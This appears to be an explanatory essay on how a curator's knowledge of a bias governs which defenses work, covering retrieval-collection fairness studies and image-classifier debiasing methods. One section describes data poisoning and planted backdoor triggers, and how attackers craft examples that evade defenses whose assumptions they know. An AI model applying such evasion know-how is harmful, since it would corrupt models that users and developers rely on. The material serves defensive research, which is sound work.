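# How a Curator's Knowledge of a Bias Determines Which Defenses Against It Can Work

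## What a curator can know about a bias, and what a defense needs to be told

A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A curator is anyone who chooses those examples, writes the instructions the finished model runs under, or picks the documents it draws on for its answers. If this material contains a bias, meaning a systematic tendency that the model's makers did not want, the model will often reproduce it. Engineers have many methods for preventing this, but what the curator knows largely determines which ones are available. Some methods work only after somebody names the bias. Others don't need the bias to be named but require other information, such as an assurance that only a few examples are bad.

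### What curators handle

Training data are the examples a model learns from. Suppose a bank wants software that sorts customer emails. It collects ten thousand old emails and gives each one a label, the correct answer for that email (such as "complaint" or "lost card"). Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers mostly match the labels.

Language models, which power chatbots, go through several stages of training. In pre-training, they process an enormous amount of text and learn to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset suited to a particular job. For example, the bank might fine-tune a general chatbot on its own best replies to customers. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of right answers. The model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring behavior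 more likely.

A prompt is text that a model receives when someone uses it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a standing instruction to a chatbot that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system also adds documents from a collection to the prompt. If a user asks the same assistant what a company earned in the first quarter of 2020, the system finds the company's results and the model answers with them in its prompt. Whoever chose the collection's documents has therefore shaped the answer. Swapping a document changes the answers without retraining, which is convenient but also means that a bad document can take effect the same day.

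The curator is often several organizations using automatic tools, not one person reading every line. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers usually prepare pre-training text by giving extra weight to sources such as Wikipedia and books and running automatic filters over what they collect. The filters can add a bias of their own by removing legitimate writing in dialects such as African American English. Language models now do some of the cleaning and rewriting too, which *DataOrchestra* (2026) calls common practice. The datasets that developers use after pre-training often come from a chain of separate scripts with, according to *CuratorKIT* (2026), no shared audit trail and no way to find out why the chain rejected an item. Vassilev and colleagues add that usually no single organization controls all the data behind a large general-purpose model. So the person who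 knew about a bias may have worked at another company and since left it.

### Three levels of awareness

In statistics, a bias distorts results systematically, whereas random error averages out. NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) starts from that definition, finds it too narrow for the risks that AI poses, and adds systemic and human bias. Covering everything a curator might face takes a slightly broader definition, one that includes social stereotypes, misleading correlations, habits that a scoring system accidentally encouraged, and planted falsehoods. Adding more of the same material does not remove any of these.

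An unaware curator does not suspect the bias. A partly aware curator knows about some biases in the material and misses others, or knows only a symptom, such as the bank's chatbot giving worse answers to older customers. A fully aware curator knows what the bias is and where it comes from. *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale that resembles this one, attributing low, medium and high awareness to people who build retrieval collections. Each level describes a curator's awareness of a particular bias, so the same person can be fully aware of one problem in a spreadsheet and unaware of another.

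Full awareness in this sense does not include knowing which rows are affected or what the model will do.

### Four separate pieces of knowledge

In an invented example, a delivery company wants a model that ranks job applications, and its curator has 10,000 old applications, each with a recruiter's rating. The recruiters tended to mark down anyone with a gap in their employment, which affected parents and carers most. The curator could know four things about this bias: what it is, which examples carry it, how it got into the data, and how it will affect the model. The curator could know any one of these without the others.

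- A retired recruiter mentions over lunch that the office never liked career gaps. The curator now knows what the bias is. But applicants describe gaps in a hundred different ways or leave them out, and some people with gaps earned their low ratings, so the curator cannot say which files are affected.
- A second panel re-rates the archive and finds 200 ratings that are much too low. The curator can list the files and has no idea what they have in common.
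- An old invoice shows that an outside agency, which the company paid by the placement, did some of the rating in a hurry one summer. That is a likely way in for a bias. Nobody recorded which files the agency handled or what its raters disliked.
- An earlier model that the company trained on the same archive ranked mothers below equally qualified applicants. The curator can expect the next model to do the same, without knowing what in the files is responsible.

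Researchers who work on removing bias draw part of this distinction. *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (2021) sorts methods into three groups: those that require the type of bias and a label on every example, those that require only the type, and those for biases that nobody has identified. The second group exists because labeling every example takes even more work than discovering the bias, which itself takes an expert.

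Naming a bias also takes judgment. *Say My Name* (Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a separate task, in which software lists words for whatever a model appears to rely on and a person decides which describe a bias and which describe a legitimate part of the task. For the delivery company, the list could include both "clean driving record" and "no career gap". Only somebody who knows what the job requires can say which one to remove.

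Which repair will work depends on how the bias got into the data. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a story about two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles too often, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague has a hiring model that rates women as less suitable, and tries the same fix without success. More data helped the smile detector because it had been trained on too few pictures of women. The hiring data recorded what human assessors thought of the candidates rather than how qualified they were, so collecting more ratings added more of the same prejudice.

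A finer division of origins comes from Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data and stops predicting it once conditions change, and they distinguish three ways for it to arise. All three could happen at the delivery company:

- The label can produce the feature. Recruiters write "call back" on files they have already rated highly, and the model picks up the note instead of the application.
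- A common cause can produce both. One branch sits in a town full of experienced drivers and happens to use its own application form, so the form goes with high ratings without having earned them.
- Selection can create a link that did not exist among the applicants. A clerk kept every highly rated file but kept low-rated ones only if they were handwritten, and in the surviving archive handwriting goes with low ratings.

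These cases are much alike for a model, because in each one some mark on the page predicts the rating. But the sensible repairs differ, and they include deleting the notes, comparing applicants within a branch, and finding the files the clerk threw away.

The effect on the model is probably the hardest of the four to know in advance, because it depends on what other patterns the model could have used and on what people do with the output. Suresh and Guttag's list of sources of harm includes a "deployment bias" that arises only after release, such as when a judge interprets a risk score in a way its designers didn't plan for. Inspecting the training data would not have revealed this bias.

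### What a defense takes as input

A defense is any procedure for keeping a bias out of a model or its answers. Most of the inputs that defenses in the literature require fall into six kinds: the bias named in words, labels on examples, a clean reference sample, a limit on the share of corrupted items, several independent datasets, and access to the model's weights. An informed defense is one that cannot run until someone names the bias or labels examples of it.

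A description in words is the easiest of these to provide. A curator can put it in a prompt or give it to a human checker as a guide to what to look for. Sometimes a description is enough to build a specialized tool. Ciranni and colleagues explain that if an image classifier relies too heavily on surface texture, engineers can design a second model that is especially sensitive to texture and use it to capture the bias that the main model should avoid.

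Other methods need to be told which examples contain the spurious feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which every example has its ordinary label and a 1 or 0 marking whether the feature is present. Each combination of label and mark defines a group. The hiring archive would have four, and the small group of people with a career gap and a high rating matters most, because a model that simply penalizes gaps will get them wrong. A training method can then concentrate on whichever group has the worst results. However, such group labels are rarely available in practice. *NeuronTune* (2025) describes one category of methods that needs them only on a small part of the data, which the developer holds back from training, and another that uses none.

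A curator also needs labels to measure how well a detector identifies bad examples. The detector's true-positive rate is the share of affected examples that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of unaffected examples that it flags. To calculate either rate, the curator must know which examples are affected, at least in a test sample. If 200 of the 10,000 applications are affected, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% will flag 180 affected applications and 490 unaffected ones, so nearly three quarters of the applications it flags will be unaffected.

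A defense that uses a clean reference sample requires less from the curator, only a modest number of examples that somebody vouches for. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) assumes 250 of them, on the standard justification that trusted people could write or check that many by hand. This is reasonable when the worry is tampering, but less so when the worry is a prejudice, because checkers can't remove a prejudice they may not recognize. For example, a recruiter who thinks career gaps are a bad sign would approve 250 ratings that penalize them.

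Other defenses need a number, such as the fraction of the data that is bad. *De-Pois* (2021) points out that TRIM, a well-known method, must be given this fraction in advance. If the curator tells such a method to discard the most suspicious 5% of 10,000 files and only 2% are bad, it discards at least 300 good files. If 10% are bad, it keeps at least 500 bad ones. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) objects that a defender does not know this fraction, which may well be zero, so a usable defense should not depend much on the guess or damage a clean dataset.

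Several independent datasets can replace both the name and the labels. Invariant risk minimization, the method that Grunenwald and colleagues examine, compares data from different sources and penalizes a model for relying on any feature whose link to the label changes between sources. If one branch of the delivery company marked applicants down heavily for career gaps and another hardly did, the difference would reveal the bias even if nobody had heard of it. If every branch marked them down equally, the method could not detect the bias, because career gaps would be linked to the label as consistently as a real qualification is.

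Access to the weights is a different sort of input because it concerns the defender's resources rather than the bias. It matters a lot to anyone who downloads a finished model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) contrasts a defender who holds the training set with one who has only the trained model and must judge from its behavior whether something is wrong. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), defenses that work after training generally require both access to the model's internals and a small clean dataset. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) also considers whether the defender controls the training procedure, which a company that rents its model usually does not.

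A defense that lacks an input can sometimes rely on an assumption instead. Some methods train a quick first model and treat the examples it gets wrong as the ones that go against the bias, so the curator does not have to label examples. These methods assume that the bias is easier to learn than the real task, and a curator who does not know what the bias is cannot check this directly.

### Accidents and plants

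Everything so far applies to an honest oversight. In poisoning, somebody deliberately places material in a training set or a retrieval collection to change what a model says. The recruiters' dislike of career gaps will not change in response to an engineer's filter, but a poisoner can find out about the filter and alter the material to evade it.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) discuss attacks that plant a hidden trigger in training data, so that the model misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. Many defenses assume that the planted examples will stand apart from the clean ones in the model's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can make examples that don't. They argue that every defense of this kind rests on some assumption, and that an attacker who knows the assumption knows what to violate. For the same reason, Vassilev and colleagues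 want the inventors of a new defense to try to break it themselves. Its performance against known attacks is weak evidence of how it will perform against unforeseen ones.

Knowing about a bias can be more useful when the bias is accidental than when an attacker planted it. Once the delivery company has identified its bias, that knowledge stays useful for as long as it uses the same archive. A curator who has identified one poisoned batch knows what the last attack looked like, but the next one may look different. A dataset card, which describes a dataset's contents and origins, helps honest users when it lists the filters that the data went through, but that list may also help a poisoner.

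Unlike most poisoning, an accidental bias can affect all the relevant data. Work on poisoning often assumes that the attacker controls only a limited share of the data, commonly below 30% according to *De-Pois*, and many defenses look for a suspicious minority. A prejudice that all the recruiters shared could affect every relevant file. In that archive, the unusual files are those of highly rated applicants with career gaps, so a defense that removes unusual files would discard the best evidence against the bias.

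## Retrieval collections cleaned by users with low, medium and high awareness of bias

Retrieval-augmented generation makes it fairly easy to test how much a curator's awareness matters, because a researcher can change the documents without changing the model. In October 2024, Hu and colleagues prepared collections like those that an unaware, a partly aware and a fully aware curator might produce, connected each one to the same four language models, and measured the bias in the answers. The stereotypes in this scenario get in by accident. OpenAI and Meta have since replaced all four models, so the results are early evidence of what can go wrong but a poor guide to how often it happens today.

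### The collections and the tasks

In this study the low-awareness curator uses a third party's documents unchecked, the medium-awareness curator removes biases about race and gender but not, for example, about age, and the high-awareness curator looks for every kind. Hu and colleagues call the three results uncensored, partially censored and fully censored collections, and they used three tasks to compare them:

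- PISA is an international school exam. The model receives facts about an American student, such as grade, parents' education and weekly minutes of English class, and predicts whether the student's reading score was high (500 or more) or low. The retrieved documents are records of other students. For the unfair version, the researchers gave every girl a high score and every boy a low one, which exaggerates the stereotype that girls read better.
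- BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) asks multiple-choice questions about short scenes, in eleven categories of bias. An ambiguous scene contains too little information to answer the question, so the right choice is "unknown". A disambiguated scene settles it. Here a fair document is a disambiguated scene with its correct answer, and an unfair document is an ambiguous scene with the stereotyped answer.
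- HolisticBias supplies opening lines for a conversation, in which the speaker mentions, for example, being a Catholic grandmother. The model continues the conversation, and Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rates the toxicity of the result from 0 to 1. To make documents, the researchers had a small language model extend other opening lines. They counted texts below 0.1 as fair and texts above 0.5 as unfair. The small model wrote too few unfair ones, so they told it to play a teacher who needs examples of biased dialogue.

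The four models were the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. For each task, 80% of the data went into the collection and 20% into the test, with at most 100 samples per bias category. Each collection had six versions, with unfairness rates (the share of documents that are unfair) of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A search program fetched the five documents most similar to each question.

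### Results at each level

With uncleaned collections, most of the models became more biased as the unfairness rate rose, and a rate of 20% was enough to produce biased answers. Hu and colleagues suspect this happens because the search program picks the documents most similar to the question, and a document that repeats a stereotype about old people will closely resemble a question about old people. Unfair documents that make up a fifth of the collection can therefore make up a much larger share of the five documents that the model reads. A curator could also easily miss them, since someone who read ten documents at random from such a collection would have about a one in nine chance of seeing no unfair ones.

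When every document was unfair, the GPT models got only slightly worse on race and sexual orientation, but a good deal worse on religion and age. The researchers guess that OpenAI had trained its models hardest against the most widely discussed biases, which seems plausible. If so, the models have had the least training against the biases that a curator is most likely to overlook.

For medium awareness, they combined unfair documents from one category with fair documents from another, then tested the model on the category with the fair documents. For example, they combined stereotypes about nationality with fair documents about race, then asked questions about race. The model often did worse than it had with a wholly clean collection, so cleaning a category was not always enough to protect it. GPT-4o became more biased on questions about race when the unfair documents concerned nationality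 or sexual orientation, and on questions about gender identity when they concerned physical appearance or disability.

GPT-4o mini also showed this kind of harm, but from different combinations. Some categories improved. Both models, for example, became less biased about physical appearance when the collection contained unfair documents on unrelated subjects. Hu and colleagues call this backfiring and suggest that such categories have little to do with the others. Eleven categories give 110 possible pairings for each model, and with such small samples, bias in some of them will rise or fall by chance. The significance tests that the researchers describe cover the uncleaned and fully cleaned collections, not these pairings. So a partly aware curator has reason to doubt that removing racial stereotypes is enough to protect answers about race, but shouldn't rely on any particular pairing.

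The high-awareness collection had an unfairness rate of zero, meaning it contained no documents that the study counted as unfair. Surprisingly, all four models still became less fair on PISA than they were without retrieval. On the other two tasks, most categories got worse by varying amounts, and age, socioeconomic status and gender got worse consistently in the GPT models.

### Fewer answers of "I don't know"

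Hu and colleagues attribute this last result to the model's greater willingness to answer. Without documents, a model facing an ambiguous question often chooses "unknown". Retrieved text seems to make it more confident, so it names somebody, and sometimes that person is the one who fits the stereotype. In their published version, from November 2025, adding a clean collection lowers the share of "unknown" answers from about 32% to 21% for GPT-4o and from 34% to 21% for GPT-4o mini.

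BBQ's scoring rule makes this effect visible. For ambiguous questions the formula, which *MASCRDM* (2026) writes out, is:

score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown" − 1)

The first bracket shrinks the score if the model rarely names anybody, since "unknown" is the correct answer to every ambiguous question. The second measures which way the model leans when it does name somebody.

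In a hypothetical example, a model gets 100 ambiguous questions. It answers "unknown" to 90 and names a person in the other 10, and 7 of those 10 answers fit the stereotype. Accuracy is 0.9, so the score is 0.1 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 0.04. After the curator connects a collection, the model names a person in 30 answers, 21 of which fit the stereotype. The score triples to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, although the stereotyped share is 70% in both cases.

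The increase from 7 stereotyped answers to 21 is a harm, but the documents have not made the model more prejudiced in the ordinary sense. The model already had the same bias, which rarely showed because it mostly answered "unknown". Searching the collection for more stereotypes would therefore be the wrong fix, and the curator would do better to get the model to answer "unknown" again.

Hu and colleagues made one change to the rule. They counted a model's refusal to answer as an unbiased answer but left it out of the accuracy. If 10 of the 90 "unknown" answers in the first case had been refusals, accuracy would be 80 out of 90, the stereotyped share would be 7 out of 20, and the score would drop from 0.04 to about −0.03. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a negative BBQ score normally means that a model's answers lean against the stereotype. Under the changed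 rule, it can also mean that the model refuses often.

This probably makes the Llama models, which scored better than the GPT models on BBQ and PISA, look better than they are. The smaller Llama model refused to answer about 10% of BBQ questions even without retrieval. According to the 2024 version, both Llama models also got fewer than half of the BBQ questions right, so part of their apparent fairness may have come from guessing.

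Later evidence partly supports the explanation. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to choose between two equally good answers, such as a male and a female philosopher, or a liberal and a conservative view of animal farming. Google's Gemma 2 refused 89% of the political questions when given no documents and 15.5% when given one. Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell from 65.5% to zero.

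Some of their other results fit this explanation less well. Gemma's refusals rose again, to 33.5%, when it had five documents instead of one. Llama 3.1 never refused in either condition, yet its score on the gender questions went from −0.07, nearly balanced, to −0.8, a heavy preference for men. A drop in refusals therefore can't fully explain the growth in bias. The collection in that experiment contained far more material about men, and Llama's answers reflected that imbalance.

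### What the clean collections contained

Hu and colleagues print some of the documents their search program retrieved from the fully cleaned BBQ collection, and these suggest a simpler explanation for some of the damage. In one test question, a parent is deciding whether to lend a car to a child or to an elderly mother, and the model must say who was reckless. Without retrieval, the model correctly chose "not known". With the cleaned collection, it chose the elderly mother. All five retrieved documents were short scenes followed by a question and a definite answer, and in one of them the parent refuses to lend the car to an elderly father caught drinking and driving.

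Every clean document names a person as the answer, because the researchers made them only from scenes that settle the question. The model was therefore given five such examples, followed by a question whose correct answer was "not known". It may have become more confident, as the researchers believe, or it may just have copied the pattern. Adding some clean documents that end in "not known" would help show which happened, and would be an easy fix if copying turned out to be the cause.

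Some of the clean documents also contain stereotypes. One describes a student as obese and says the student was, as expected, no help with a group project. In two others, a man with a name common among Black Americans is trying to buy meth. These documents passed as fair because the stated answer follows from the scene, but any curator checking for stereotypes would have removed them.

On PISA, "clean" means the original student records. If the girls in them scored higher, as girls generally do in PISA reading, a model trained on them will predict more high scores for girls, and the fairness measures will show a gap. Whether that gap counts as bias is debatable, but even a careful curator could not remove it without altering real scores.

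A more basic limitation is that the study included no curators. The researchers simulated awareness by setting the share of unfair documents, with high awareness meaning a share of exactly zero. A real curator who knows all about age stereotypes will still miss some of the documents that contain them, and nobody knows what share of unfair documents an unaware curator typically ends up with. The experiment measures the effects of a given collection, but the researchers assumed how a curator's knowledge shapes that collection.

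The BBQ collections may also not match their stated unfairness rates. The published procedure for building them sets the unfair share at p ÷ (1 + p), where p is the unfairness rate. That gives 17% for a rate of 0.2, which is close to the intended 20%, but only 50% for a rate of 1. A later calibration step may correct the mix, but the procedure doesn't define it. If the mix wasn't corrected, the "fully unfair" BBQ collection was half fair, and a truly unfair one could do more harm than the study found.

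### Ordinary documents

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, used ordinary text, which is closer to what most companies' chatbots search than a collection of quiz questions is. They varied the model, the search program and the source of the documents, and asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 1,000 stereotyped sentences. The table gives the share that each model agreed with, without retrieval and with web pages found by a keyword search or a search by meaning.

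| Model | No retrieval | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 40.7% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 37.4% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% |

Retrieval made the three smallest Llama and Mistral models worse and the other four better. Retrieving from Wikipedia gave much the same pattern as retrieving from web pages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that model size explains the difference, because a larger model can better recognize and discount a biased passage. They may be right, but the 1-billion-parameter model's score of 2.3% without retrieval is suspicious. It is far better than GPT-4o mini's, and a model that answered "no" to nearly everything would get it without understanding the questions.

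Both studies tested GPT-4o mini, and retrieval made it less fair in one and fairer in the other. The difference could come from the documents, but the questions differ too. When a model is asked whether it agrees with a stereotype, the fair answer is "no", so retrieved text can't make it less fair by shifting it away from "unknown".

Findings on Llama 3 8B conflict even more sharply. Zhang and colleagues found that the model agreed with up to four times as many stereotypes after retrieval. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, object that earlier studies, including Hu's, used very short documents. When they gave the model 250-word passages from Wikipedia or a general web crawl, it showed less bias than without retrieval in nine of ten categories, and its overall bias score fell from 2.72 to about 2.3.

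The most likely explanation is again the measure. Parihar and Cheng rely largely on benchmarks that compare a stereotyped wording with its opposite and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Retrieved text on many subjects could weaken that preference and still make a small model more likely to say "yes" when asked to agree. To find out whether a collection is safe, a curator would have to test it with the kinds of questions users will ask.

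Parihar and Cheng also told the model to reason step by step before answering. With retrieval, this raised the overall score to between 3.4 and 3.5, which is worse than having no documents. Without retrieval, it made almost no difference. They ran each experiment once, on a small model, so the result is little more than a reason for others to check larger reasoning models.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the three-level experiment on a current frontier model. Hu and colleagues' published version adds four small open models, including two sizes of Qwen3. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) applies BBQ to newer systems such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it studies the models themselves. The trend in Zhang's table suggests that stronger models would cope better with ordinary documents, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would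 still say "unknown" after reading five confident answers.

### What the defenses must be told

Hu and colleagues tried several repairs that require no knowledge of the bias. They replaced their search program with a keyword search, added a reranker (a program that reorders the search results by relevance), added text to the user's query, and had a language model summarize the documents before the main model read them. Only the summarizer helped much. It cut the average toxicity of the retrieved text from 0.714 to 0.202, presumably because its training led it to leave out the worst parts.

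These tests on HolisticBias used fully unfair collections, which put the reranker at a disadvantage because it can only choose among the documents it is given, and none of them were fair. It might do better on a collection that is 20% unfair, which is closer to what a careless curator would have. The published version adds some results for clean collections in an appendix.

It also adds automatic filters and cautionary prompts. For GPT-4o mini with fully unfair documents, filtering with Perspective API lowered the toxicity of the answers from 0.062 to 0.051, and filtering with OpenAI's moderation tool lowered it to 0.055. The filtered answers were still more toxic than the same model's answers without retrieval. The better of two instructions to avoid bias lowered toxicity from 0.062 to 0.034, with almost no overhead.

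The Perspective result is partly circular because the same tool both labeled documents as unfair and scored the answers. These filters rely on a vendor's definition of toxic language, so the curator doesn't have to name the bias. But that definition would not cover a table of exam scores in which every boy has failed, or the polite statement that the elderly mother was reckless.

FairFilter, which Zhang and colleagues propose, requires slightly more from the curator, who supplies a written list of categories but no labeled examples. Before the main model answers, FairFilter reads each retrieved document together with the question and judges whether the document could introduce bias. The prompt for this step lists race, gender, religion, age, nationality, sexual orientation and "other related aspects". A second prompt then restores any rejected document that is essential to the answer, so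 that a useful source is not lost just because it mentions a sensitive subject.

With web pages and semantic search, FairFilter cut Llama 3 8B's agreement with stereotypes from 25% to 4.2%, below its rate without retrieval. Mistral 7B's agreement rose from 39.6% to 42.6%. The method relies on the model to recognize in a document the bias that it fails to keep out of its own answer, and evidently only some models can do this. It also probably works best for the categories named in the prompt, most of which a partly aware curator would have thought of anyway.

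Zhang and colleagues' other method, FairFT, retrains the search program to prefer documents that lead the model to a fair answer. It needs a set of questions with fair answers already written. This extra information helped very little for Llama 3 8B, since agreement fell only from 25% to 22% at best.

Some methods require knowing which words express the bias. *DebiasRAG* (2026) describes a system that keeps a set of biased words and makes the model less likely to produce them. Such a list can deal with slurs, but it is less useful against the stereotyped answers in BBQ, because "the elderly mother" is a harmless phrase and the correct answer to other questions.

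Others need to know which group each document belongs to. Haque, Fu and colleagues, in *Fair RAG*, reorder the retrieved documents toward a target mix of groups, so somebody has to define the groups and choose the mix. An even split is the obvious choice, but Zhao and colleagues' work shows why it may be the wrong one. They model the bias of the answers as a weighted sum:

answer bias = (weight 1 × bias of document 1) + (weight 2 × bias of document 2) + … + the model's own bias

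A document scores +1 if it belongs to one group and −1 if it belongs to the other, and the bias of each position is the average score over all questions. The weights measure how strongly a model responds to the document in each position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a bias of −0.1 and reads two documents, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2. If both positions are evenly split between the groups, the answers keep the model's bias of −0.1. To bring the total to zero, the curator can leave the first position evenly split and fill the second from the +1 group for three questions out of four. The second position then has a bias of 0.5, and 0.2 × 0.5 cancels the −0.1.

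Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, FARO, does this for many questions at once. It searches for the most relevant documents that keep the predicted bias within a limit, which they set at 0.1 in either direction. To find the weights, they ran each model on every combination from a fixed set of document mixtures (243 combinations for five documents). On political questions, the formula accounted for 90% to 99% of the variation in answers for mixtures not used to fit it. For Gemma on gender questions with five documents, it accounted for only 40%, perhaps because Gemma refused so many of them. FARO reduced the bias in most of the settings they tested.

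Of the methods here, FARO requires the most from the curator. Someone must name the bias, reduce it to two opposing groups, label every document in the collection, and measure the weights again for each new model. The curator can then correct for a lean in the model itself, which cleaning the collection would not do. However, Qwen's liberal lean on the political questions was so strong that choosing documents may not fully offset it. The labels also cover only one bias at a time, so a collection balanced between liberal and conservative views could still quote men nine times out of ten.

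## Image classifiers: why data alone cannot show which feature is the bias

Methods like FARO need somebody to name the bias and label every item for it. Image classifier researchers have worked hard to manage with fewer of these labels, or none, but one group has proved that pictures and their class labels are not enough in general to show which feature is the bias.

A standard example is a bird classifier that relies on the background. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset, in which a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, by placing photographed birds against pictures of land or water. Most of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a network got 97.3% of test images right on average, but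 only 60% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

The researchers could see this failure because they had created the bias and knew to score each combination separately. A curator who didn't suspect the background would have seen only the 97.3%.

### Group labels on every training image

Training works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Ordinary training reduces the average loss over all images. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the data, so a network can get them wrong at little cost. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) reduces the loss of the worst group instead:

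minimize over θ: max over g of [(1 ÷ n_g) × total loss on the images in group g]

Here θ is the network's weights and n_g is the number of images in group g. If the four groups had average losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5, only the 1.5 would count until training lowered it enough that another group had the highest loss.

Computing this requires a background label for every training image, and even then the method may not help. A large network can memorize all its training images, including the 56 rare ones. Every group's training loss then falls to almost zero, which leaves the method nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognize blond hair and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. With standard settings, group DRO classified 41.1% of the worst group correctly, the same as ordinary training. When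 they stopped training early, before the network could memorize the images, group DRO's score rose to 88.3%, while ordinary training's fell to 25%.

Group labels also protect only against the bias the curator had in mind, as *NeuronTune* points out. If one photographer took most of the waterbird pictures and put a watermark on them, labels for land and water would not stop the network from relying on the watermark.

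### Labels on a small validation set

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) wanted to avoid labeling the whole training set. Their method, *Just Train Twice*, first trains an ordinary network for a limited time and lists the training images that network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on the same data, with each listed image repeated many times.

A network early in training relies heavily on the background, so its mistakes should include many of the images with misleading backgrounds. On Waterbirds, the list of mistakes contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of the list, compared with about 1% of the training set.

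The curator still has to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassified. Developers usually choose such settings by comparing results on a validation set, which is data they hold back from training. Liu and colleagues used a validation set with group labels and picked the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy. When they instead picked by average accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

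On Waterbirds, a validation set of only 119 labeled images worked as well as the full one, although halving that number lowered the score to 76%. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the practitioner must still know about the spurious correlation and define the groups accordingly. The method therefore saves a lot of work for a curator who is fully aware of the bias, but is much less useful to one who is unaware of it.

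### No labels, and an assumption instead

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at the same time. They deliberately make one of them biased, by using a loss that emphasizes examples it already finds easy. The main network then gives each example a weight that depends on how badly the biased network does on it:

weight = biased network's loss ÷ (biased network's loss + main network's loss)

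If the biased network has a loss of 3 on an image of a waterbird on land and the main network has a loss of 1, the image gets a weight of 0.75. For a waterbird over water, the losses might be 0.1 and 0.9, which gives a weight of 0.1.

The method assumes that the bias is easier to learn than the real task, so a network learns it first. Nam and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with each digit mostly in its own color. They trained a network to name the digit and tested it on images in which color and digit were unrelated. It got 50.3% right, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased images. When the task was to name the color instead, the misleading link with the digit did almost no harm, and accuracy was 99.97%. They call a bias "malignant" if it lowers accuracy and "benign" if it doesn't.

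Learning from Failure did well where its assumption held. When 99.5% of the training images followed the link between digit and color, it reached 63.4% accuracy on the unbiased test, compared with 35.3% for ordinary training and 59.7% for group DRO with full labels.

But this method has settings too. The table shows worst-group accuracy in Liu and colleagues' experiments and the group labels each result required.

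| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure | Validation | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Ordinary training | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | None | 44.1% | 24.4% |

Without any group labels, both special methods did worse than ordinary training with well-chosen settings. Labels for the validation set mattered more here than the choice of training method.

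### The impossibility theorem

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that better engineering can't, in general, remove the need for labels beyond each picture's class label. Two different processes can produce exactly the same pictures and class labels, even though the real feature in one is the bias in the other. A method that receives only this data can't determine which process produced it. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because both processes could have produced that data too.

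In the formal version, an environment is a set of data gathered under particular conditions, such as one hospital's X-rays. An invariant feature is a direct cause of the label, so its relationship to the label stays the same in every environment.

Let Y be the label, X_v the invariant features and X_s the spurious ones. The theorem covers any joint distribution P(X, Y) that mixes data from several environments, with P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0. It states that there are alternative features X_v′ and X_s′ with two properties:

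- X_v′ differs from X_v and includes at least one feature from X_s.
- X_v′ and X_s′, together with some random noise, generate exactly the same P(X, Y).

The proof is short. In the simplest case there is a single invariant feature, and the alternative process just swaps the roles, so that X_v′ = X_s and X_s′ = X_v. The ordinary rules of probability allow this way of writing any joint distribution:

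P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s) × P(Y | X_s) × P(X_v | Y, X_s)

The right-hand side describes a way to generate the data. For Waterbirds, we would choose a background, then choose the type of bird with the right probability for that background, and then draw a bird to match. This produces the same collection of images as choosing the background last. If there are several invariant features, swapping one of them is enough.

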